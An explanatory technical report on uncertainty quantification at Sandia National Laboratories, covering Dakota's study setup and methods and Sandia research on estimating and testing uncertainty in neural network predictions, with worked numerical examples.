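# Uncertainty quantification for neural networks at Sandia National Laboratories, and the Dakota toolkit

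## Running an uncertainty study with Dakota

Uncertainty quantification (UQ) estimates how far a model's prediction may be from the truth, usually as a probability distribution or an interval. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons and engineering laboratory that a Honeywell subsidiary runs for the Department of Energy, needs these estimates because its engineers are responsible for hardware they can seldom test under the conditions it would face in use. A realistic reentry test, for instance, uses up a rocket. *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* (Vigil, 2026) describes one such flight, which gave engineers measured vibration data for the nonnuclear parts of the first new US nuclear weapon in nearly 30 years. Between flights, engineers depend on simulation. The optimization and UQ group in Sandia's Center for Computing Research (CCR) develops Dakota,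 the laboratory's open-source software for estimating how uncertain a simulation's results are.

Engineers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty ("aleatory" in Sandia's simulation papers) is variation from noise or chance, such as daily changes in a factory process's temperature, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, for example when nobody has measured a physical constant well or when it is unclear which equations apply. More data or a better model can reduce it.

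Bayes' rule states how data should change what one believes about an unknown parameter θ:

p(θ | d) = p(d | θ) × p(θ) / p(d)

The prior, p(θ), describes what the analyst thought about θ before seeing the data d. The likelihood, p(d | θ), measures how well each value of θ accounts for those data. The posterior, p(θ | d), is the product of the prior and the likelihood, divided by p(d) so that the total probability is one.

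A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with an offset, and passes the sum through a curved function such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match known examples. An ordinary network that predicts a physical quantity returns one number with no estimate of its error. Bayesian neural networks and ensembles of networks are designed to provide that estimate.

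### Setting up a study and reading the results

Dakota picks input values, runs a separate simulation code with each set, collects the outputs and computes statistics from them. The simulation code supplies all the physics. *Dakota, A Multilevel Parallel Object-Oriented Framework for Design Optimization* (Adams, Bohnhoff and colleagues, 2021) describes Dakota as an interface between simulation codes and iterative methods. Sandia began the project in 1994 as a set of optimization tools for its own engineers. The Department of Energy later cleared version 3.0 for open-source release, as reported in Sandia's *Sandia’s DAKOTA Toolkit on Web and available for free*. According to Sandia's *About Dakota*, the early public versions used the GNU General Public License, and versions since 5.0 use the less restrictive LGPL. On November 17, 2026, Sandia released Dakota 7.0, which supersedes version 6.24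 of May 2026 and lets users build a study in Python code. Until then every study started from an input file, and the file's structure is still the easiest way to see what a study consists of.

The input file has up to six blocks, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Overview of Dakota* lists as environment, method, model, variables, interface and responses. The variables block requires the most judgment. For each uncertain input, the analyst chooses a distribution (normal, lognormal, uniform, Weibull and a dozen or so others, or a histogram of measurements) and specifies correlations between inputs that vary together. If the evidence does not support any distribution, the analyst specifies an interval instead. Dakota cannot check these choices, so too narrow a distribution on a material property will produce a result that is precise but wrong.

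The interface block connects Dakota to the simulation. Usually, Dakota writes the input values to a file, calls a script that runs the simulation, and reads the results from another file, so users don't have to change the simulation's source code. Sandia National Laboratories' *Advanced Simulation Code Interfaces* covers tighter connections, including those to Matlab and Python.

*Uncertainty Quantification*, a chapter of Sandia National Laboratories' Dakota manual, illustrates the remaining steps with a toy problem. The simulation is a formula whose first output is (x₁ − 1)⁴ + (x₂ − 1)⁴, and both inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. Latin hypercube sampling with ten samples divides the range of each input into ten segments of equal probability, draws one value from each segment, and shuffles the x₁ and x₂ values into ten pairs. Small sets of purely random draws tend to clump. In the developers'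 comparison with five samples, four of the five random values of x₁ fell between 0.35 and 0.55.

After ten runs, Dakota reports a mean of 0.384 and a standard deviation of 0.403 for this output, with a 95% confidence interval on the mean from 0.096 to 0.672. It also prints the share of samples below each threshold the user specified. Three of the ten outputs were below 0.1, five below 0.2 and seven below 0.6. Dakota then prints correlations between inputs and outputs. The partial correlation, which adjusts for the other input, is about −0.97 for x₁ and −0.96 for x₂, so the two inputs matter about equally. In a real study, these correlations could help an analyst decide which input to measure better.

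Since the toy problem is a formula, calculus gives the true mean, 0.4. The estimate missed by 0.016, although the confidence interval extends 0.29 to either side. The interval is wider than the sampling error warrants because it is calculated as if the samples were purely random, ignoring the even spacing of a Latin hypercube. That spacing helps most when the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, as it is here. The interval covers only the error from using ten runs instead of infinitely many, so it does not account for errors in a simulation's physics.

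### Choosing a method

Sandia National Laboratories bases the choice of method on the computing budget, the accuracy wanted and how the analyst has described the input uncertainty. Sampling is the natural place to start. It works with any simulation, smooth or not, and needs no derivatives. For plain random draws, the error formula does not depend on the number of inputs. The drawback of sampling is that it needs many runs.

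In a hypothetical example, an electronic component fails if it exceeds a certain temperature in a fire. One simulation of the fire takes an hour, and the true failure probability p, which the analyst does not know, is 0.01. The share of N random runs that end in failure has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For 1,000 runs that is about 0.003, nearly a third of p. Reducing the error to 10% of p requires (1 − p)/(0.1² × p) runs, or 9,900, which would take more than 13 months if run one after another. For a failure probability of one in ten thousand, the same relative error requires almost a million runs.

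An analyst who needs only a bound, not an estimate, can use far fewer runs. Dakota includes a rule from the statistician Samuel Wilks that the largest output of 59 random runs is, with 95% confidence, at or above the 95th percentile. The chance that all 59 fall below that percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. By the same arithmetic, 299 runs with no failures would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the failure probability is below 0.01. But the failure probability of the component in the example is exactly 0.01, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one of those runs would fail, and the analyst would then have to estimate the probability instead.

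Reliability methods concentrate model runs near the failure boundary. They transform the inputs into independent normal variables with mean zero and unit variance, so that probability density falls off equally in all directions from the origin. An optimizer then looks for the point on the failure boundary closest to the origin, called the most probable point. If the boundary is flat, this point's distance from the origin, β, determines the failure probability, and a β of 2.33 corresponds to a probability of 0.01. The variant that needs the fewest runs skips the search and extrapolates from the output's slope at the mean inputs. With two inputs and central differences for the slopes, it needs five runs.

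Sandia National Laboratories compares the two on the ratio of two correlated lognormal variables. For the probability that the ratio is below 0.4, the variant that takes less computation gives 0.155, while the full search gives 0.048, which agrees with the exact answer, so only the search is usable in the tail. This test favors the search, though, because the boundary becomes a straight line after the transformation. Where the boundary curves sharply or failure can happen in several separate regions, a local search may find one point and miss the rest. Dakota has a global method for those cases, which fits an approximation to the boundary and keeps adding simulation runs where the boundary is still uncertain.

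Polynomial chaos expansions replace the simulation with a polynomial in the uncertain inputs. The terms match the input distributions, with Hermite polynomials for normal inputs and Legendre polynomials for uniform ones. This makes the terms orthogonal, so the mean and variance follow from the coefficients without further sampling. Dakota finds the coefficients by numerical integration or by regression on a set of runs. If the output varies smoothly, the error shrinks exponentially as the degree of the polynomial rises, much faster than with any sampling method. A full cubic in five inputs has 56 coefficients, so a hundred or so runs may be enough where sampling needed thousands. The method is a poor fit for fifty inputs, where the same cubic has 23,426 coefficients. It is also a poor fit for a component that melts or snaps at some temperature, because a jump in the output prevents the fast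 convergence.

All of this assumes that the analyst can defend a probability distribution for each input. Interval analysis requires only a lower and upper bound. In the developers' example, the width and thickness of a beam each lie somewhere between 1 and 10, and Dakota searches for the smallest and largest possible weights, which are about 1 and 100. The result doesn't indicate which weights in that range are more likely. If the analyst had entered the two inputs as uniform distributions, Dakota would have given a weight above 90 a probability of about 0.6%, but that figure would have depended entirely on an assumption nobody had evidence for. This is the main argument for keeping epistemic inputs out of the probability calculation.

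Describing inputs only by intervals gives wide output ranges. Dempster-Shafer evidence theory can narrow them by letting the analyst give several intervals for one input, with a weight on each. Its results are lower and upper bounds on a probability, called belief and plausibility. In one of Dakota's examples, the probability that an output is at most 0.2 lies between 0.27 and 1. The inputs may not justify a narrower range, but one this wide is little help in making a decision. Dakota can also combine intervals with probability distributions in a nested study, where an outer loop varies the interval inputs and each pass runs a full probabilistic study. This multiplies the number of model runs by the number of outer passes.

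Bayesian calibration works in the opposite direction, inferring inputs from measured outputs. The input distributions serve as the prior. Dakota's likelihood treats the differences between simulation and experiment as Gaussian, and Sandia warns that the form of the likelihood can greatly influence the results. The posterior rarely has a formula, so Dakota usually samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. The manual's example uses stress and displacement data from each of ten experiments on a beam to update the distributions of the beam's stiffness and width. Dakota then reports credible intervals, which show how the remaining parameter uncertainty affects the output, and prediction intervals, which also include measurement error and so describe where the next observation should fall.

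Each step of the walk requires running the model, and a chain may need hundreds of thousands of steps. At one hour per run, as in the fire simulation, 100,000 steps would take more than eleven years.

Multifidelity sampling reduces the computing time a study needs while still using the detailed simulation. The analyst runs the detailed simulation a limited number of times and runs a faster version, perhaps with a coarser mesh or some physics left out, on the same inputs and on many more. The extra fast runs show how far the small shared sample is off by chance, and the estimator uses that difference to correct the average from the detailed runs. If the two versions have a correlation of 0.95 and the faster one takes almost no computing time, the variance of an estimated mean drops by about 90%, about what ten times as many detailed runs would achieve. A poor fast model makes the method inefficient,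 but with properly chosen weights it does not bias the answer toward the fast model's errors. The method usually improves estimates of failure probabilities less than estimates of means, because the two versions must predict failure in the same individual cases.

Much of Dakota's recent development has gone into methods that divide runs among several models. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dakota 6.20* (May 2024) introduced an estimator that assigns runs to groups of models. Sandia National Laboratories' *Version 6.24 (2026/05/15)* (2026) added analytic derivatives to the calculation that divides the budget among models, making the division more accurate and stable.

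### Surrogates and the neural network in Dakota

A surrogate is a fast approximation used in place of a slow simulation. To build one, the analyst runs the simulation at a spread of input points and fits the surrogate's coefficients to the results. According to *global*, Sandia's manual page for surrogates that span the whole input range, Dakota's default for most types is five training runs per input. The fire example with five uncertain inputs would then need 25 hours of simulation. The analyst could then evaluate the surrogate a million times with almost no additional computing time, which would reduce the sampling error on the failure probability to about 0.0001.

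That figure is misleading because the surrogate itself has error. Suppose the peak temperature is roughly normal and, near the failure threshold, the surrogate predicts temperatures that are too high or too low by a tenth of a standard deviation. The estimated probability then moves from 0.010 to about 0.013 or 0.008. This change is as large as the sampling error of the original 1,000 runs, and evaluating the surrogate more times will not reveal it. An analyst who uses a surrogate for rare failures therefore needs to know how uncertain it is at the inputs where failure begins.

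A Gaussian process provides such an estimate. It assumes that the correlation between outputs at two input points decreases with the distance between them, and it predicts a new output from the known ones nearby. It also calculates a variance for each prediction, which is small close to the training runs and larger away from them. Dakota's global reliability method uses this variance to decide where to run the simulation next. The variance is itself an estimate, because its accuracy depends on the fitted correlation.

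Dakota's neural network surrogate works differently from most networks now in use. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Models* the formula is

f(x) ≈ tanh(tanh(xA₀ + θ₀)A₁ + θ₁)

where x is the list of inputs, A₀ and A₁ are weights, and θ₀ and θ₁ are offsets. There is a single hidden layer. Dakota draws the input weights A₀ and offsets θ₀ at random and never trains them. It estimates only A₁ and θ₁ from the simulation runs, by a variant of a "direct training" method that D. C. Zimmerman of the University of Houston published in 1996. With the first layer fixed, the fit is close to an ordinary regression on a set of random curves, and it avoids the long iterative training of a conventional network. A solver adds hidden units one at a time and uses cross-validation, that is, prediction of runs left out of the fit, to decide how many to keep. The speed matters in optimization, where Dakota may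 refit a surrogate at every iteration for every output.

The network does not report its own uncertainty, and none of the options in Sandia National Laboratories' *neural_network* produces a variance or an interval. The options set the maximum number of hidden units and the range of the random weights, and export or import a fitted network. Another option, for controlling the random weights, is inactive. Users can request overall error measures, such as the root-mean-square error under cross-validation or on held-out runs. Each measure gives one figure for the whole input range, so a network could score well and still be very inaccurate near the failure threshold, where there may be only a handful of runs.

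In Sandia National Laboratories' *surrogate*, the Dakota developers do not recommend the neural network for any situation. They generally recommend a Gaussian process for a global surrogate, except for large data sets and extrapolation. With more than two or three thousand points, a Gaussian process can take a long time to build. Far from its data, it falls back to its underlying trend, and the developers prefer a cubic polynomial for extrapolation. Noisy data also call for caution, because the standard Gaussian process passes through every training value it keeps, including numerical noise that a quadratic polynomial would smooth out. The developers put the practical limit for all these fitted surrogates, including the network, at around 30 to 50 input parameters. Many simulations fit within that limit, but a network that takes in an image or a whole temperature field exceeds it.

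Users who want a modern network can supply their own in Python. Dakota can call it as a surrogate through Sandia National Laboratories' *experimental_python*, an interface the developers still label experimental. The surrogate can return one or more outputs and, optionally, first and second derivatives, but the documented outputs do not include a variance. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Version 6.23 (2025/11/17)* (2025), Dakota can also run UQ methods that users write in Python, starting with that release. A simpler way to make up for the missing variance is to connect the network as if it were the simulation and have it return two responses, the prediction and its standard deviation. Dakota will compute statistics on both, but the network's own code has to produce the standard deviation.

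## Computing uncertainty for a neural network's prediction

An ordinary network returns a number for any input, including inputs unlike its training data. In *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rushdi, Eckert and colleagues (2020) warned that networks tend to be overconfident, which could do harm when computationally demanding simulations or national security decisions depend on them. They wanted the reported uncertainty to grow as an input moves away from the training data. This matters most in scientific machine learning (SciML), which uses machine learning to replace, correct or complement physics simulations. Each training example may take hours to compute, so the training set is small and has wide gaps.

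### A library of methods and its link to Dakota

Ahmad Rushdi and two co-authors, Laura Swiler and Brian Adams, worked in CCR's optimization and UQ group. An August 2020 version of their slides lists Swiler and Adams under Dakota and names Dakota and the Energy Department's weapons simulation program as funding sources. The work had started a year earlier with a single approximate Bayesian method, and *Fusing Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Rushdi, Swiler and colleagues, 2019) listed ensembles of networks as future work.

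By 2020 the library included Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, along with test functions from Dakota and a public collection. In the regression tests, the researchers added noise to samples of a known function of one variable, fitted a network to them, and plotted the predicted uncertainty band against the true curve. The network had two hidden layers of 512 units and 264,193 adjustable parameters.

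The preliminary results favored deep ensembles. Their uncertainty bands were smooth and conservative, and training took little compute because five networks were enough. But Rushdi and colleagues concluded that no method suits every kind of function, and plots of a few one-dimensional curves are weak evidence for ranking methods. They also noted that in real problems nobody has a true uncertainty to compare with.

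The library does not appear to have become a Dakota feature. Sandia researchers later released a separate Python library called QUiNN, which adds uncertainty estimates to networks built in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning package. In *Quantification of Uncertainties in Neural Networks (QUiNN)*, Sargsyan, Murgoitio-Esandi and Diaz-Ibarra credit the Energy Department's fusion office and Sandia's internal research fund, not Dakota. A QUiNN network could supply the standard deviation that Dakota needs from an outside model, though users would probably have to write the code to connect the two.

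### Why a network is harder than a simulation

In principle, Bayesian calibration works on a network as it does on a simulation, with the weights as the unknown parameters θ, but it is hard to choose a prior for the weights. An engineer who calibrates a model of a steel beam knows that the stiffness is around 200 gigapascals and can center a prior there, but nobody knows what the 3,000th weight of a network should be. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Machine Learning and UQ*, Catanach and Duersch (2020) consider priors critical for accurate UQ but hard to quantify for models this abstract.

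The usual prior for each weight is a normal distribution centered on zero. Rushdi, Swiler and colleagues, in *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning Models*, point out that with this prior, the most probable weights are the ones that ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would find. This makes the prior convenient but not necessarily right. Its width affects how much predictions can vary between training points, where an engineer most needs the uncertainty estimate.

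The number of weights also makes uncertainty harder to compute. Physical models often have too few parameters to match reality, while networks often have far more than the data can determine, so many different sets of weights fit equally well. Some of these sets compute the same function, because swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of only ten units has 3.6 million such orderings. The posterior therefore has a huge number of identical peaks, in addition to any that represent different functions.

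### Bayesian methods

A Bayesian network's prediction for a new input x* is an average over all possible weights:

p(y* | x*, d) = ∫ p(y* | x*, θ) p(θ | d) dθ

The factor p(y* | x*, θ) is the prediction from one set of weights, and it includes the aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. The posterior p(θ | d) determines how much that prediction counts in the average. Epistemic uncertainty appears when sets of weights all fit the data reasonably well but their predictions differ. The average covers only networks of the chosen architecture, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the architecture is wrong.

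For the network in the 2020 tests, this integral has 264,193 dimensions, and nobody can compute it exactly. Instead, one draws sets of weights from the posterior, or from an approximation of it, and averages their predictions. To get a 90% credible interval, one adds a random noise value to each prediction and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. The Bayesian methods differ in how they draw the weights.

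With thousands of weights, almost any long random step in MCMC lands on a network that fits the data badly, so a simple random walk has to take small steps. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Radford Neal introduced to neural networks in his dissertation, uses the slope of the posterior to take longer steps. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is −log p(θ | d), so probable weights lie in the valleys. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, computes its path in many small steps, and proposes the point where it ends up. Exact motion would keep the total energy H constant, but the computed path is slightly off, so the algorithm corrects for the error by accepting the proposal with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)).

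*Evaluating the quality of uncertainty quantification enabled deep learning models* (Ries, Adams and colleagues) describes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the gold standard for Bayesian networks because it has theoretical backing and makes no approximations. The method captures how weights compensate for one another, though a finite run can stay in one region of weight values and miss others that fit just as well. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. A run that keeps 1,000 samples and computes the gradient 50 times for each needs 50,000 passes through the training data, and every later prediction takes 1,000 network evaluations. That is manageable for a network with a few hundred weights and a hundred simulation runs as training data, but not for a large network.

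Variational inference (VI) turns the sampling problem into an optimization. The analyst picks a simple family of distributions q(θ), and the algorithm searches for the member closest to the posterior. It does so by maximizing

E_q[log p(d | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

where E_q is an average over weights drawn from q, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The expression rewards weights that fit the data and penalizes moving away from the prior. The awkward constant p(d) drops out.

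In a common version called Bayes by Backprop, each weight has a mean μ and a number ρ that sets its standard deviation. Each training step draws a standard normal value ε, sets the weight to μ + log(1 + exp(ρ)) × ε, and adjusts μ and ρ by the usual gradient method. Training adjusts twice as many numbers as it would for an ordinary network, but takes much less computation than MCMC.

This version of VI treats the weights as independent. Suppose the posterior gives two weights a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.95. The closest pair of independent normal distributions gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.95², or about 0.1. If a prediction depends on the sum of the two weights, VI gives it a standard deviation of 0.44, when the correct value is 1.97. If it depends on their difference, VI again gives 0.44, when the correct value is 0.32. VI can therefore overstate or understate uncertainty,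 although the larger error here is an understatement. Ries and colleagues add that VI's approximation improves with more data, while MCMC's improves with more computing time. This is a disadvantage for VI in SciML, where data are the scarce resource.

### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble does without a posterior. The analyst trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Each network has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a noise variance σ²(x), and training minimizes

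½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

over the training examples. A network can reduce the penalty for a bad miss by raising σ², but the logarithm makes that costly where the predictions are good. The version in the 2020 library also trains on inputs shifted slightly in the direction that increases the error most, which smooths the predictions.

Suppose five networks predict the peak temperature of an electronic component in a fire as 410, 418, 405, 430 and 412 degrees, each with a noise variance of 36. The ensemble's prediction is the mean, 415. The deviations from it are −5, 3, −10, 15 and −3, and the average of their squares is 73.6. Adding the average noise variance of 36 gives a total variance of 109.6, or a standard deviation of about 10.5 degrees.

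About two-thirds of that variance comes from disagreement between the networks, which more simulation runs near this input should reduce. If the component fails at 440 degrees and the total uncertainty is roughly normal, the failure probability is about 0.85%, compared with about 0.0015% from the noise alone. But five networks give only a rough estimate of the disagreement. Removing the network that predicted 430 lowers the variance between networks from 73.6 to 21.7.

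A larger ensemble would fix that, but it would not reveal an error that all the networks share. They have the same architecture and training data, and if those push every prediction toward 415 when the true value is 440, the spread will not show the error. In the simulated regression test by Ries and colleagues, deep ensembles, which had been labeled "conservative" in 2020, produced intervals that were far too narrow.

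A bootstrap ensemble trains each network on a different set of examples, drawn with replacement from the original data and equal to it in size, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. The spread of the networks' predictions estimates how much they would change with a different sample of training data. With 25 simulation runs, each network trains on only about 16 distinct runs on average. Losing about a third of such a small set can make the individual networks noticeably worse. As with deep ensembles, the computation grows with the number of networks, and Ries and colleagues trained 100 networks for each kind of ensemble.

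Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout, originally a way to prevent overfitting, deletes a random share of the units at each training step. If the deletion continues at prediction time, repeated runs on the same input give different predictions, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. The method is popular because it is very easy to add to an existing network. It also has an approximate Bayesian interpretation.

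The main weakness of Monte Carlo dropout is the dropout rate, which practitioners often set to a customary value such as 0.3 without fitting it to the data. For a single layer that feeds the output, with the usual rescaling of the surviving units, the variance of the prediction is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the dropout rate. Changing p from 0.3 to 0.5 with the same weights therefore makes the uncertainty band about 50% wider, even though the data and the physics are unchanged.

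Much the same methods are still in use. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) lists variational inference, dropout, deep ensembles and networks in which only some weights are Bayesian among the practical options for neural network surrogates. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) describes several existing Bayesian methods as "either cheap or reliable, but not both".

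### Making Bayesian inference affordable

Reese Jones, Cosmin Safta and other Sandia researchers have tried to get closer to the quality of MCMC with less computation. *Uncertainty quantification of neural network models of evolving processes via Langevin sampling* (Safta, Wonnacot and colleagues, 2025) studies systems whose response depends on their history, such as a polymer that relaxes after being stretched. Its model uses one network to update a hidden internal state over time and another to turn that state into a measurable output.

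Langevin sampling follows the equation

dθ = ∇ log p(θ | d) dτ + √2 dB

where τ is an artificial time and dB is random noise. The slope pulls the weights toward a good fit while the noise keeps them moving. After long enough, the weights visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Unlike Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method has no accept-or-reject step, which makes it easier to train by gradients. Safta and colleagues had an additional network learn the slope, ran many trajectories in parallel, and kept the last point of each.

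The first test used a model with just two parameters, whose true standard deviations could be calculated as 0.80 and 1.14. Langevin sampling matched the first and came within 7% of the second, while VI gave 1.46 and 1.73. This version of VI allowed the two parameters to be correlated, so the independence assumption cannot explain its error. For a chemical reaction that can settle into either of two states, a 321-weight model with Langevin sampling reproduced both states, while VI with independent weights found only one.

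The researchers then used a soft polymer filled with glass beads to test a variant that needs less computation. It treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain and fits the rest as single values. In a simplified elastic model with 28 weights, 4 were uncertain. Keeping the other 24 at their original best fit put the predicted distribution 18% further from the data than treating all 28 as uncertain. Refitting the 24 alongside the sampling put it 29% closer than treating all 28 as uncertain, probably because four dimensions are easier to sample well.

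The results for the full polymer model were weaker. Of its 1,207 weights, 119 were uncertain, and the predicted standard deviations were on average two to four times those in the data. Such wide bands are inaccurate, though an engineer might accept them as a safety margin. The method also scales badly in this form. The network that learns the slope had about 43,000 parameters, and its size grows with the square of the number of uncertain weights. Applying the same design to all 264,193 parameters of the 2020 test network would require about 209 billion parameters.

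Padmanabha, Safta and colleagues (2024), in *Condensed Stein Variational Gradient Descent for Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks*, reduced the number of weights instead. Stein variational gradient descent trains an ensemble of N networks together, and each update depends on all of them:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + (ε/N) Σⱼ [k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ∇ log p(θⱼ | d) + ∇k(θⱼ, θᵢ)]

Here ε is the step size, the slopes are with respect to θⱼ, and k is a measure of similarity that shrinks as two networks move apart. The posterior term pulls the networks toward good fits. Unlike in a deep ensemble, where the networks are trained independently, the slope of k pushes them apart, so they spread over the posterior instead of all settling on its peak.

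Interchangeable hidden units make the repulsion less effective, because two networks that compute the same function can look far apart if their units are ordered differently. To address this during training, the condensed method uses a prior proportional to exp(−λ|θ|^α) to push unneeded weights toward zero, and deletes those that become negligible. It then sorts the units in each layer by the sum of their outgoing weights and places all the networks on a common layout. Weights in the same position now have similar roles, so their spread across the networks can be interpreted.

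In the test, ten networks learned from 80 noisy examples how a rubber-like material resists deformation. Each network started with 1,020 weights. The final count was between 17 and 29 for the priors that favor zeros most strongly, and 127 for a normal prior. The group's earlier method, which pruned first and estimated uncertainty afterwards, had kept 1,005 weights with the normal prior at similar accuracy. Since the computation in a training step is roughly proportional to the number of weights, late steps with the normal prior should need about an eighth as much.

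Pruning also makes a small ensemble easier to justify, because ten networks can differ from their average in at most nine independent directions, which is very few for 1,020 weights but a fair number for 17. Simply adding networks did not work. Results held with up to about 50 networks, but 100 showed signs of overfitting or crowding, likely because the repulsion kept some networks out of the most probable region. Rønning, Nalisnick and colleagues report the opposite failure, that the standard Stein method underestimates uncertainty even for small Bayesian networks. A good fit to one smooth material law is not enough to show whether condensing fixes this.

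### A network inside a finite element simulation

In all these tests the network's output was the final answer. Engineers may instead want a network to replace only the slowest part of a simulation, and then its errors pass through the rest of the calculation. Bergel, Montes de Oca Zapiain and Romero (2023) studied this in *Neural network ensembles and uncertainty estimation for predictions of inelastic mechanical deformation*. Their simulation was a finite element model, which divides a solid into small blocks and balances the forces between them. They modeled a 3-centimeter steel bar as three blocks. The middle block deformed permanently, which is slow to compute, so a network replaced that block's calculation and predicted 24 force components from 24 displacements.

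The researchers trained 20 Bayesian networks with VI, each with one hidden layer of 100 units. They chose the priors by trial and error, aiming for a balance between accuracy and diverse predictions. Since running all 20 in a real application would cost too much, they assumed an engineer would use five. For each way of loading the bar, they drew 100 different groups of five and compared each group's stress prediction with the full finite element result:

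F = |true value − group mean| / group standard deviation

F is the error in the group's mean prediction divided by the standard deviation of its predictions. In the fire example, the five predictions have a standard deviation of 8.6 degrees. If a detailed simulation gave 432 degrees, the error would be 17 and F would be about 2. Bergel and colleagues took the 95th percentile of the 100 F values at each load and interpolated between loads. For a new load, the estimated range is the group's mean plus or minus the interpolated F times its standard deviation. Using known errors in this way corrects for bias that the networks share, which their spread alone cannot show.

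They calibrated F on grids of 8, 27, 64 and 125 loads and tested it on 512 others, some outside the training range. A test load met the target if the ranges from at least 90 of the 100 groups contained the true stress. With 27 or more calibration loads, roughly 70 to 85% of the test loads met the target. The grid of 8, which covered only the corners of the training range, did much worse, particularly for loads inside the training range.

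Some of the largest F values came from near the middle of the training range, where the networks agreed closely on a wrong answer. Among the loads that the researchers examined in detail, the four outside the range had smaller errors. For this bar, neither close agreement among the networks nor a load well inside the training range was a reliable sign of an accurate prediction. The published success rates exclude the 5 to 7% of simulation runs that failed to converge.

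Every calibration load requires a full finite element simulation, which the network is meant to avoid. Simulating three blocks takes almost no time, but Bergel and colleagues warn that calibration could become prohibitively slow for meshes with millions of elements. The network saves time only if engineers then use it for enough new loads to make up for the time spent on training and calibration.

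## Testing whether the uncertainty is right

Bergel and colleagues had the full finite element results, so they could tell that some of their networks agreed on a wrong stress. Any test of an uncertainty estimate needs cases like these, with known answers and outside the network's training data. Such cases are easier to find when a network predicts a quantity, such as a temperature, than when it sorts inputs into categories.

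### Coverage, width and calibration error

Suppose a method gives an interval from Lᵢ to Uᵢ for each of n test cases, and the true values are tᵢ. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value:

coverage = (1/n) Σᵢ 1(Lᵢ ≤ tᵢ ≤ Uᵢ)

where 1(·) equals one if the condition holds and zero if it does not. For 90% intervals, coverage should be close to 0.9. A coverage of 0.7 means the intervals are overconfident, and 0.99 means they are wider than they need to be. The average width is

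width = (1/n) Σᵢ (Uᵢ − Lᵢ)

Interval width means little without coverage, because a narrow interval can miss the true value. If two methods both reach the target coverage, the one with narrower intervals is better.

For a surrogate that predicts a temperature, tᵢ is the output of a simulation run left out of training, so an engineer can measure coverage directly, but getting enough runs is difficult. With 25 held-out runs, a method whose 90% intervals are exactly right would still show coverage of 0.8 or less about one time in ten.

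A classifier's uncertainty is harder to check. For each input, the classifier gives a probability π, for example that a pixel contains a target. Researchers can observe whether the pixel contains a target, but not the probability itself. An interval for the yes-or-no answer would be useless, since it could only be "no", "yes" or "either", so the interval has to be for π. Researchers can check its coverage only if they know the true π, which in practice means they must have written the process that generated the data.

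With real data, the usual check is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into B bins by confidence, which is the probability the network gives to the class it picks, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct picks:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Suppose 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and 80 of them are correct, while another 300 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 189 of them are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.03, and the ECE is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.03, or about 0.05.

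A method can have a low ECE and still understate epistemic uncertainty. The formula doesn't use the intervals, so shrinking each one to a single point would leave the ECE unchanged. Errors in the predicted probabilities can also cancel within a bin. Suppose the class a network picks has a true probability of 0.6 in half of the cases and 0.8 in the other half, and the network gives 0.7 every time, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.72. About 70% of its picks are correct, so the ECE is close to zero, but none of the intervals contains the true probability.

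### Searching a simulated image for targets

Daniel Ries, a Sandia statistician, and his colleagues ran into this problem while looking for small objects in hyperspectral images, which record the light from each pixel in hundreds of narrow wavelength bands. Their image was a detailed simulation of a suburb of Rochester, New York, with 211 bands and pixels of one square meter. They scattered 125 green discs over it, with radii from 0.1 to 4 meters, and partly hid some under foliage. They trained the networks on the left half of the scene and used them to search the right half.

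In *Target Detection on Hyperspectral Images Using MCMC and VI*, Ries, Adams and Zollweg (2023) trained the same small Bayesian network with MCMC, which took about 21 minutes, and with VI, which took about 4 seconds. To make the uncertainty useful to an analyst, they defined a high confidence set of pixels that the software could handle automatically. A pixel belongs to this set if the posterior gives at least an 80% chance that π is above 0.8, or at least an 80% chance that π is below 0.2.

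One example in the paper is a pixel with a predicted probability of 0.99 and a 90% interval from 0.01 to 0.999. An ordinary classifier would report only the 0.99, and the pixel would look like an almost certain target. The rule keeps it out of the high confidence set if more than a fifth of its posterior lies below 0.8. If 5% of the posterior lies below 0.01, the average over the posterior is at most about 0.95, so the 0.99 can't be that average, which is the paper's usual point estimate. It would have to be a median or the output of a single best-fitting network.

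The training method made a large difference. The researchers trained both versions on one rendering of the scene and tested them on nine, with different atmospheres and times of day. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the MCMC version found 95% of the high-confidence pixels that were about a fifth covered by a disc, and the VI version found 25%. The two did equally well when a disc covered more than about 40% of the pixel. VI needed expert tuning to reach these results, while MCMC worked immediately. Even a 5% false alarm rate means tens of thousands of false alarms in a scene of over 1.5 million pixels, almost all of them empty.

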